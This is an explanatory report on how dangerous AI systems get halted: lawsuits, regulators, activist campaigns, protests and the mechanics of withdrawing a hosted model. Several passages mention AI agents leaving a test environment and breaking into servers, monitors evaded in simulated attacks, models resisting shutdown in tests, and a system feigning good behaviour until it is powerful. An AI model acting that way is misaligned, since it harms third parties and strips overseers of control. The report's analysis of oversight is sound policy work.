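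Florida also argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The distinction is reasonable, because a company loses far more by stopping alone than by stopping along with its rivals. Altman's support for a common limit doesn't mean he consents to an order against OpenAI alone.

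OpenAI had also recently announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the pause made an order unnecessary. But Florida could reply that ordering the company to do what it was already doing would cause it little hardship.

An order to halt development also fits the original lawsuit poorly. A temporary injunction normally protects what the plaintiff could win at trial, and the June complaint, filed before the July break-ins, was about how OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT to Floridians. OpenAI could argue that Florida's consumer law does not govern how a company trains models in other states. The judge would also have to define an "independent" safeguard precisely enough for OpenAI to know whether it was complying. The complaint supports the requests about children's data and misleading claims much better, so a partial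 injunction seems more likely than a halt to new models.

In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, still listed the case as under deliberation and listed no ruling or other step after the motion.

### One account or a whole model

On 9 April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI anonymously in California, and four days later a judge ordered the company to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. She said the chatbot had fed his delusions about her and helped him write false clinical reports, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She also alleged that OpenAI's automated system had deactivated his account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human reviewer had restored it the next day. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he had recently left a mental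 health facility when she sued.

Judge Harold Kahn granted a temporary restraining order on 13 April that kept the account locked until a hearing on 6 May. He also told OpenAI to give the woman's lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

| | One account, California | New models, Florida |
|---|---|---|
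| Who is at risk | One woman | Floridians in general |
| Evidence of coming harm | Alleged death threats, an arrest and a recent release | Many incidents, most with no known real-world harm |
| Cost to OpenAI | Almost none | Possibly billions of dollars |
| Effect on other users | None | Everyone waits for newer models |
| Speed | Order four days after she sued | No ruling listed seven weeks after the motion |

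The comparison is weak evidence that courts act more readily against one user than against a whole model. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before the woman sued, so Kahn only had to stop the company from restoring it. His ruling was also a short emergency order, which requires less evidence than the injunction Florida wants.

Other cases suggest that a narrow request isn't always enough and that a broad one can succeed. Uthmeier's Snapchat request covered only children in one state, and he lost because the law behind it was probably invalid. In 2001, a federal judge ordered the music-sharing service Napster to stay offline until its filters blocked every infringing song. An appeals court upheld her order the next year, and the free service never returned. Napster's opponents had a clear legal right, copyright, and could prove that people were violating it every day.

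Napster also shows that an order about one feature can stop a whole service if the company can't separate the lawful part from the rest. The same thing happened to Fable 5 in June 2026. A developer that can block particular users or abilities is therefore less likely to face a total shutdown.

### Who may sue

State attorneys general are in the best position to sue over a danger to the public. Consumer protection laws let them act without showing that they were harmed themselves, and they can demand documents before filing. But they are often elected politicians, who may choose targets for publicity or avoid suing a large local employer.

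Other plaintiffs need standing, a personal stake in the case. In federal court they must show that they have suffered an injury or soon will, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling could remedy it. The woman in California could easily have met this test. Someone who believes a future model might kill everybody probably couldn't, because judges tend to treat a speculative danger shared by the whole population as a matter for Congress.

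Competitors can sue if they lose business to unlawful conduct, such as false advertising or copying. An order against false advertising would change the advertisements and leave the model running. But a lawsuit can close a small company without any order. In May 2020, the publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, which made an AI tool for legal research, for copying its material. Ross blamed the cost of the case when it shut down in January 2021, four years before a judge ruled on whether the copying was lawful. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford much longer lawsuits.

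Campaign groups can't sue in federal court just because they oppose a system. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that a group doesn't gain standing by spending money on a cause. A group can sue on behalf of members who have been harmed, or under a state law that gives it the right. Some other countries make it easier for groups to sue. In February 2020, after civil rights groups sued, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system for predicting welfare fraud, because the law authorizing it violated the right to private life.

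### Free speech and platform immunity

Developers argue that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Courts are especially hostile to orders that block speech in advance, and an injunction against a whole model would block millions of harmless answers along with the dangerous ones. OpenAI, which is defending three lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

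Whether ChatGPT counts as a product matters because a plaintiff can win a product liability case by proving a defect, without showing that the company was careless. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls this the most consequential part of Uthmeier's case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a similar case proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before he killed himself. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design and said she wasn't ready to hold that its output was speech.

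Free speech is a much weaker defence for agents that act on their own. Breaking into a company's servers is not protected speech, even if an AI model does it by writing text. A court could order a developer to stop running such agents with internet access without restricting what a chatbot tells its users.

Platform immunity comes from Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for material that other people supply. A chatbot developer has a much weaker claim to this protection than a social network does, because the developer's own model writes the answers. The developer's claim is stronger when the model merely repeats a web page or a user's own words.

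### Why most suits end in money or product changes

The Character.AI case ended without a court ordering anything to stop. In November 2025, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations but kept the chatbot available to adults. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the boy's mother and several other families.

Settlements like this suit both sides. Families usually sue after the harm is done, so an injunction can't undo their loss, and lawyers who work for a share of the damages are paid only if the family receives money. The company avoids a public trial and a ruling that other plaintiffs could use. By changing the product early, it also weakens the case for an injunction, since the plaintiff then has to show that the danger remains. A judge is also supposed to refuse an injunction if money would fully compensate the plaintiff.

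Such changes can still make a system safer. A developer can remove much of the danger a chatbot poses to suicidal teenagers by fixing how it responds to them, without shutting it down. This works less well for dangers that come from a model's general abilities, such as hacking, because there may be no single feature to remove.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than most courts by making companies delete models. It has mostly done so when a company built a model on data it should not have had:

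- In January 2021, the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which had turned on facial recognition by default for most users of its photo app while implying that they had to choose it.
- In March 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms built on data from Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The FTC had accused it of collecting the data without proper parental consent.

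The reasoning is that a company shouldn't keep what it gained by breaking the law. That doesn't cover a model whose developer obtained all its data lawfully, however dangerous the model is. Copyright law has the same limit. A court can order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models on that basis in 2023, but the remedy depends on how the company trained the model, not on what the model can do.

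The FTC extended the remedy in December 2023, in a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff followed or confronted them. The FTC's main complaint was that Rite Aid had failed to prevent foreseeable harm to customers. Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

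The FTC could try the same approach against a frontier model. The law lets it act against a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury, so it doesn't have to wait for a disaster. It must also show that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and that the benefits don't outweigh it. A developer with hundreds of millions of satisfied users would strongly dispute the claim about benefits. A judge might also ask why the FTC needed the model deleted when stronger safeguards or a temporary ban would be enough. Everalbum, Weight Watchers and Rite Aid all settled, so the FTC didn't have to defend deletion in court in those cases.

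To stop a system quickly, the FTC can ask a federal court for a temporary injunction. The statute requires the judge to weigh the FTC's chance of winning against the other interests involved. Courts have traditionally not required the FTC to prove irreparable harm, which gives it an advantage over almost any private plaintiff. But the FTC has recently moved towards lighter enforcement. In December 2025 it cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing tool, because it thought the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

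## How activists get a system withdrawn

Because activists can't shut down an AI system themselves, they have to move someone who can. They have often managed this, though mostly with systems much smaller than a frontier model. Two studies collect such cases: *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, and *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Redden, Brand and colleagues. Most of these examples come from them:

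| Route | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing harm | The system's owner | A charity switched off its chatbot two days after an activist posted the advice it gave |
| Pressing staff or customers | The company's managers | Google let a military AI contract lapse after thousands of its employees protested in 2018 |
| Alerting regulators | An agency | Clearview AI stopped selling facial recognition in Canada in 2020, after press reports led privacy commissioners to investigate |
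| Backing lawsuits | A judge, or an owner who settles | Idaho had to restore care budgets that an algorithm had cut |
| Changing votes | Elected officials | The city of Somerville, near Boston, voted 11–0 in 2019 to stop its staff using facial recognition |

A campaign can win without stopping the system. After Google left, the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

Campaigns often use several routes, and the government may act last. Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in 2020 after a Reuters investigation. Three years later, the Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using it for five years.

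### Forty campaigns against harmful algorithms

Johnson and colleagues searched three databases of AI incidents and research articles for algorithms that critics wanted removed, whether or not the critics succeeded. They also asked activists and academics for cases, and ran extra searches for countries outside the US and Europe. They picked 40 cases that covered a range of fields and had enough public records to reconstruct what happened. They stopped adding cases when they no longer found new patterns. Public bodies used about two-thirds of the 40 systems, for work such as policing and assessing benefit claims. The rest included chatbots and software for employers, hospitals and landlords.

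Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of the study. Some, like Microsoft's Tay, lasted only hours after people noticed the harm. In 2020, British exam boards withdrew grades set by an algorithm about a week after announcing them. Oregon dropped a tool for screening reports of child abuse two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, but the pilot had already run for four years.

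The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though some skipped a phase or returned to an earlier one:

1. Discovery: people learn that the algorithm exists, or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before the public heard about it.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence by testing the algorithm or requesting records. In Missouri, nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could see how a proposed algorithm would change their care.
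3. Dissemination: critics publicise what they found, usually online or through the press.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds, often by denying the harm and later retracting the denial. Critics who got only a private reply were less likely to get the system fixed or abandoned.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces the owner to stop.
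6. Death: the owner stops using the system and deals with the harm it did, or doesn't. Most owners never revisited the algorithm's past decisions.

Most of the owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Forcing owners to do so under existing law took much longer, often several years, and cost a lot. The lawyers in the Idaho case spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. A new law that banned a type of algorithm outright was quicker.

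The study relied on public documents, so some withdrawals described as "by choice" may not have been voluntary. An owner who gave in to shareholders or ran out of money for the project might never have said so.

### A chatbot and a care formula

The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, launched a chatbot called Tessa in February 2022. In May 2023, the broadcaster NPR reported that the charity was firing its helpline staff, who had decided to form a union, and planned to send people to Tessa instead. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying in a public comment, then deleted it and retracted the accusation. Two days after the activist's post, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down.

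Tessa had been running for 15 months before its seemingly very fast withdrawal. The row over the helpline gave people a reason to examine Tessa closely.

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set each person's hours of care, and most people's hours fell. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. Nobody at the state could explain an individual cut, and officials resisted recipients' requests to return to human assessment. Legal aid lawyers sued, journalists covered the patients' stories, and in 2018 a state court ruled the algorithm invalid.

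The court objected to how the state had adopted the algorithm, so officials could still adopt another one properly. The state later paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs. Hundreds of others who had lost care received no compensation, and the organisation that developed the algorithm paid nothing.

Tessa, the charity's chatbot, was easier to stop than Arkansas's algorithm because anyone could talk to it and take a screenshot, and nothing else depended on it. The charity also needed the trust of the people Tessa might hurt, and publicity was enough to make it willing to stop. Arkansas used its algorithm to decide who got care, and for years it was unwilling to stop. Patients needed a judge to overrule the state, and officials had to scramble to train human assessors when the algorithm was switched off.

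### Why 24 out of 40 is not a success rate

Johnson and colleagues chose cases that were well documented and varied, so their 60% figure can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed in general, and they don't claim that it can. They also counted a system as abandoned if even one user had dropped it. PredPol, a predictive policing product, counts as abandoned although dozens of US cities had bought it and only some gave it up.

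How far off the 60% is depends on which campaigns leave good records. The study has 1.5 successes for every failure, so:

true ratio of successes to failures = 1.5 ÷ k

Here k is how many times more likely a successful campaign is to enter the study than a failed one. If k is 10, the true ratio of successes to failures is 0.15, and only 13% of campaigns succeed. k could easily be that high, because the press reports cancelled algorithms but not unanswered petitions. But k could also be below 1, because a failed campaign can get years of coverage, while one that succeeds because the system's owner quietly gives in gets none. If k is 0.5, 75% of campaigns succeed.

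### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

In 2020, Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff searched for public-sector automated systems that governments in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found 61 cases. Of these, 31 involved systems already in use and 12 involved systems still in development or testing. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many on facial recognition.

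| Factor in the decision | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |

Each system has about 2.4 factors on average, counting the rarer ones, so nobody can tell from these figures how many systems protest alone would have stopped. "Legal action" also includes nine city council bans, which came after years of campaigning.

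Activists' criticism contributed to many cancellations, but the most common factor was that officials doubted the system worked. This makes these successes harder to repeat against frontier AI, where a model can be dangerous because it works so well. A company would lose a great deal by withdrawing a model that finds software flaws better than nearly all human experts, while an agency loses little by cancelling a fraud detector that accuses innocent people.

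A system that obviously fails can stay in use for a long time despite criticism. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly accused thousands of people of owing the government money, ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and lawsuits.

The study covers only cancelled systems, so it can't show whether protest made cancellation more likely. It also isn't fully independent of the other study, because both include cases such as the Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI and predictive policing in Los Angeles.

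### How a frontier model differs

Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affect whether and how quickly an owner abandons an algorithm. They warn that their account may not fit general-purpose AI, so the last column is a rough judgement about a leading model with a billion users.

| Factor | Abandonment is easier when | A leading frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Users or subjects | People use the system themselves | Easier, unless the victims are outsiders |
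| Stated purpose | Critics can attack a clear aim | Harder: it has thousands of uses |
| Dependence | Nothing else relies on the system | Much harder: other companies build on it |
| Public notice | The public hears about it early | Mixed: launches are public but internal tests aren't |
| Access | Outsiders can test it | Easier after release, harder before |
| Visibility | Criticism gets press coverage | Easier |
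| Law | Officials can ban this kind of system | Harder in most countries |

Whether a system is withdrawn probably depends most on how much people rely on it and how much revenue it brings in, so counting the rows would be misleading. In the study, consumer products were withdrawn faster than government tools, and all four chatbots went offline at least temporarily. But the chatbots were free, and few people relied on them. Activists who want a popular model withdrawn may face their most effective opposition from its users, like those who got OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

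When a city stops using a policing algorithm, its residents are safe from that algorithm even if the company still sells it elsewhere. Dropping a model that can hack hospitals would leave a city or state's own hospitals about as exposed as before, because people elsewhere could still use it to attack them. The laws in the study also banned only using algorithms, not developing them, so similar laws would not have stopped the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

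### Parents against Character.AI

Parents who sued Character.AI won a larger change than most campaigns against commercial AI have, though much less than some of them wanted. Megan Garcia filed the first lawsuit in October 2024, over the death of her 14-year-old son. That December, two Texas families asked a court to take the whole service offline until the company fixed its dangers.

Character.AI added some protections for teenagers but kept them as users. Pressure increased in September 2025, when Garcia testified to the US Senate and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. On 28 October, senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The next day the company announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations.

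The parents' cause had most of the features that helped earlier campaigns. The victims were users, the conversations were on record, and the parents had standing to sue. The company could also give up the part of its business that caused the outcry and keep most of its users, since it said minors made up less than 10% of them. Nobody can say how much of the change the lawsuits caused, because judges, senators and regulators were pressing the company at the same time.

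Activists would find it much harder to campaign against a model that attacks strangers' computers, because the developer couldn't solve the problem by excluding one group of users, and few victims would be as sympathetic as a grieving parent.

### Boycotts

A boycott makes carrying on more expensive. In the earlier example, a company expects to lose $100 million by running a dangerous model and $500 million by stopping it, so it carries on. If B is the business that a boycott will cost the company only if it carries on, the company stops when:

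$100 million + B > $500 million

To get the model withdrawn, a boycott has to cost the company more than $400 million in revenue. At $20 a month, that means about 1.7 million subscribers leaving for a year. They would also have to be willing to return if the company withdrew the model, because withdrawing it would not win back people who had left for good.

The best-known boycott of an AI company so far, the QuitGPT campaign, had aims other than getting a system withdrawn. In early 2026, it urged people to cancel ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a group supporting President Trump. Many more users left at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, whose terms Anthropic had just refused. Within days, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance to the contract.

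Customers can get a quick concession from a leading developer, at least when a rival offers a similar product. But changing a contract costs a developer far less than withdrawing a model, and ChatGPT stayed online throughout.

### Protests, hunger strikes and blockades

Only a few of the 40 campaigns held in-person protests, and all of those opposed a system meant for a particular place, such as one apartment building. Protesters against frontier AI have asked for much more.

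| Action | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| StopAI blocks OpenAI's headquarters, February 2025 | An end to the development of AGI and superintelligence | Police cut the chains off the door |
| Hunger strike outside Anthropic, September 2025 | A meeting with Dario Amodei, an admission of the danger and a call to end development | No response from Amodei in 30 days |
| Hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A halt to development if other companies also halt | No public promise to halt |
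| Walkout in 50 US cities, October 2026 | A freeze on AI development while Congress writes rules | No freeze |
| PauseAI rally, November 2026 | A moratorium on advanced AI | No moratorium |

None of these actions got a model withdrawn, and most were small. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office during the October walkout, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, drew around 1,000 people, as Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Hundreds more protested in London on 5 December with Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK.

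The movement is gaining allies whose main concerns are other issues. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a page by the organiser, Irreplaceable, lists a nurses' union, a consumer group and several climate groups as partners in the October walkout. In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were forcibly removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Common Dreams (2026) reported that one protester talked about jobs and clean drinking water. A broad coalition can win more votes, but withdrawing one dangerous model would do little for someone worried about water.

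Local demands may have better prospects, as they did in the 40 campaigns. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on permits for large data centres, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Environmental groups had been calling for such pauses, though it is unclear how much they influenced the decision. The order can slow new construction, but it doesn't shut down any model.

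Campaigners who turn to elections face a well-funded opponent. Common Dreams cites a projection that Leading the Future, a political group that supports the AI industry, would spend $200 million on the 2026 midterms.

#### The blockade of OpenAI

On 22 February 2025, members of StopAI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chains, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026).

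One of them, a retired engineering teacher called Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial in 2026. She hoped to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm. Her lawyer had subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but a judge quashed the subpoena (Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026)). The jury convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She served a two-week sentence and gave an interview from jail, which Democracy Now! broadcast in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026).

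The blockade can't have interrupted OpenAI's models, because they run in data centres, not in its offices. It also took place on a Saturday. Any effect would have come from publicity, and the blockade got little. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend StopAI's press conference before the trial, although the jail sentence later brought some national coverage.

StopAI got far more attention for an incident it didn't want. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that the authorities linked to a StopAI co-founder, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. The co-founder then disappeared. Such threats can make it easier for a company to treat peaceful critics as a security problem.

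#### Whether direct action helps

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside DeepMind, thinks this kind of protest works. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he cites coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and support from DeepMind employees. The coverage is easy to check, but the only evidence given for the employees' support is his own account, and it is hard to tell whether the strike changed any decision.

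He demanded only that DeepMind halt development if other companies did the same, The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported. Critics replied that the other companies would never all halt unless a government forced them to, so the promise would change nothing. They also thought a hunger strike would unfairly make a villain of anyone who didn't give in.

Conditional promises are more valuable than the first objection implies. A company can sincerely agree to a joint halt even if it would refuse to stop alone. A public promise to do so could help officials justify a rule that applies to all companies. Florida has already cited AI leaders' statements in favour of limits in arguing for an injunction against OpenAI.

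Research on other movements suggests that blockades can hurt the group that carries them out and help its allies. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less after reading about its more extreme protests. A 2022 study by Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that radical tactics by one group could increase support for a more moderate group with the same cause. If that holds for AI, the arrests of StopAI activists might help ControlAI, which briefs members of Congress, more than they help StopAI. This is only a guess, because the participants were reading about other causes.

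### Whether to let small accidents happen

Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's US branch, told Democracy Now! that the main obstacle in Congress is lack of awareness, and used the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents to explain why the government should step in. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that people rarely support banning a technology until they have seen it do harm, so safety work that prevents small accidents could make a ban on dangerous AI research less likely and a catastrophe more likely. They suggest it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

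Under some assumptions, the benefit of a ban can look far greater than the harm from the accident that led to it. For example, if an accident kills 100 people but leads to a ban that lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the ban saves 8 million lives on average, given a population of 8 billion.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that such a strategy is ethically permissible. It would make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might be unnecessary. The people who died would not have agreed to this. The figure of a tenth of a percentage point is also made up, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real one.

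Letting an accident happen to win support for a ban might not work. A company can present a small accident as a glitch that it has fixed, while a very large one might come too late for a ban to help. Sterri and Skjelbred think the biggest problem is that there may be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Campaigners would also lose credibility if people found out that they had chosen not to prevent an accident.

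Activists can still reasonably publicise an accident that has already happened, as one did with Tessa. The incidents of 2026 show roughly what that can achieve. They hurt nobody physically, and they helped prompt new bills in Congress and Florida's request to halt OpenAI's new models, but they didn't lead to a ban. Much of the evidence came from the developers' own reports, and companies will have a reason to disclose less if activists answer every disclosure with a demand for a shutdown.

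Sterri and Skjelbred would rather build a movement around job losses. They expect rapid automation to anger workers in many countries at once, and think unions could use that anger to win an international ban on frontier AI research. A company can't easily dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch, and society already accepts that firms may replace workers with machines.

Their plan has a similar flaw, which they partly admit. Workers would have to suffer enough to mobilise, so in the short run campaigners might have to oppose policies that reduce the harm to workers, or even speed up automation. High unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power or give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. Campaigners who sped up automation would also have to hide this from the workers they hoped to recruit.

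## Carrying out a shutdown and keeping the system off

Once someone with enough authority decides to take a model offline, engineers have to switch it off everywhere it runs. Most frontier models are hosted, meaning customers use them over the internet and never hold a copy. A hosted model usually runs on servers the developer controls and on others that belong to its cloud partners.

### How a developer withdraws a hosted model

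The developer first makes its servers refuse new requests. Willison (2026), a programmer, recorded when this happened to Fable 5 on 12 June. His script sent the model a greeting every minute through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The model last answered just before 9:58pm Eastern Time. A minute later, he got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had received the government's letter 4 hours and 38 minutes earlier.

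The developer also has to stop work in progress. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and new ones started on a different model. Ending sessions is enough for a chatbot, but an agent may have started programs on other computers, which can keep running after the model stops. It may also have collected credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, that anyone who finds them could still use. Someone has to stop those programs and cancel the credentials, and often only the organisation that issued a credential can cancel it.

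Cloud partners have to shut off their own copies of a model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps the models it sells in accounts that their developers can't enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*, so Anthropic itself could not switch off Amazon's copies of Fable 5. At 9:26pm AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", as Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records. Revoking access blocked customers but did not necessarily delete anything, and Fable 5 was back on Amazon's service on 1 July, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

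Finally, the developer has to find the copies its own staff use for research and testing. Customers can't see these, and an outsider would struggle to check that the developer had stopped them all.

### What outsiders can do without the company

| Step | Developer | Cloud company | Data-centre owner | Network operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one model | Yes, on its own service | Yes, for copies it sells itself | No | No |
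| Stop one agent | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Cancel credentials | Those it issued | Those it issued | No | No |
| Cut off all of a developer's models | Yes | Yes, on servers it rents to the developer | Yes, in its own buildings | Partly, since users can get round a block |
| Find every internal copy | Yes, if its records are good | No | No | No |

Most measures available to outsiders would affect more than the dangerous model. Amazon could have blocked the copies of Fable 5 that it sold, even if Anthropic had objected. But a cloud company usually can't tell which model a developer is running on rented servers, so it might have to cut off every model there to stop one. The owner of a data centre can turn off the power, which would also stop any other customers' work on the same machines. A network operator can cut the building's internet connection, which would prevent an agent inside from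 attacking anyone outside, but the model would keep running.

The government therefore depends heavily on the developer's cooperation to withdraw one model. It would need less cooperation to stop everything the developer runs, but officials would be much more reluctant to order that. In the first worked example, a government attempt to stop a model had a 0.8 chance of succeeding. If the company's refusal to help cut that chance to 0.4, the government's overall chance of shutting down a publicly dangerous model would halve, from 0.34 to 0.17.

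The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, would leave the shutdown itself to the company. Under the text from the Office of Congressman Lieu, the homeland security secretary could order a company to shut down a model after a serious incident. The company would also have to keep the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that the shutdown was complete. Officials would then check, for example by inspecting the company's premises. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

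A company that disobeyed would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. If the model earned more than that, paying might be cheaper than complying, though the government could also go to court. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this covers the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents were taking a test, although they had left the test environment by then.

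### Emergency procedures announced in 2026

OpenAI described its new procedure in August. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or unit of text. They pass anything worrying to larger AI systems, which check what the model has done for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the monitoring system pages staff, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

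A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met these targets. That would still be much faster than on 19 July, when OpenAI took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its tests. The rule also now requires staff to stop a run when they are unsure. It helps less when they are confident but wrong, as the staff who let a run continue in June may have been.

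The monitoring covers only part of what OpenAI runs, namely all use of Astra with tools, and training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. People still decide when to shut a system down, though the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). In September, OpenAI told two members of Congress about this work but declined to give them the logs from the July break-in, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the new system would have detected the break-in.

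Anthropic has published more test results, and some of the earlier ones were poor. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes 40 simulated attacks, each run past its monitors ten times. Half of the attacks escaped the monitors all ten times, and only eight were caught every time, Axios reports. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed. Anthropic has since added the monitors that did better in its trials after the summer's incidents. But all these tests concern detection, which is useful only if somebody then stops the bad behaviour.

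Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on 10 October that an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task", which he called an emergency brake. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to treat any advanced model as an insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He also wants them to keep the controls outside the model and never let it check its own work. Nadella was mainly addressing companies that use AI models. A bank that followed his advice could stop its own use of a model, but not other companies' use of it.

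| Procedure | Status | Public evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model worldwide | Anthropic did it in June | Strong: customers lost access the same evening |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | In use | OpenAI's own estimate that its monitoring would have caught the July agents earlier |
| OpenAI's automatic shutdown | A goal | None |
| Anthropic's monitoring | In use | Its own trials, with mixed results, and METR's attacks on it |
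| Microsoft's emergency brake | A principle | None |
| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | On sale | MuleSoft's statement that an agent can't evade it |

Fable 5 did nothing to prevent its withdrawal, so the June case doesn't show whether a company could stop a model that tried to keep running. The OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025) reports that some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests. Axios notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

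### Copies that the developer can't switch off

**Published weights.** A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete the copies they host, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. The largest open models need a server full of expensive chips, so many users couldn't run them if cloud companies refused. Anyone who owned such a server still could, and smaller models run on an ordinary computer. The AI Kill Switch Act would do little here because, as drafted, it covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

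Published weights also help safety because nobody can take them away from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to investigate the July intrusion.

Shutting down copies abroad depends mostly on who runs the servers. Amazon offered Fable 5 from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm, according to AWS (2026), and one American company could block both. If a Swedish company had held the weights and run them itself, US officials could have threatened it with penalties, but they would probably have needed Sweden's help to make it stop.

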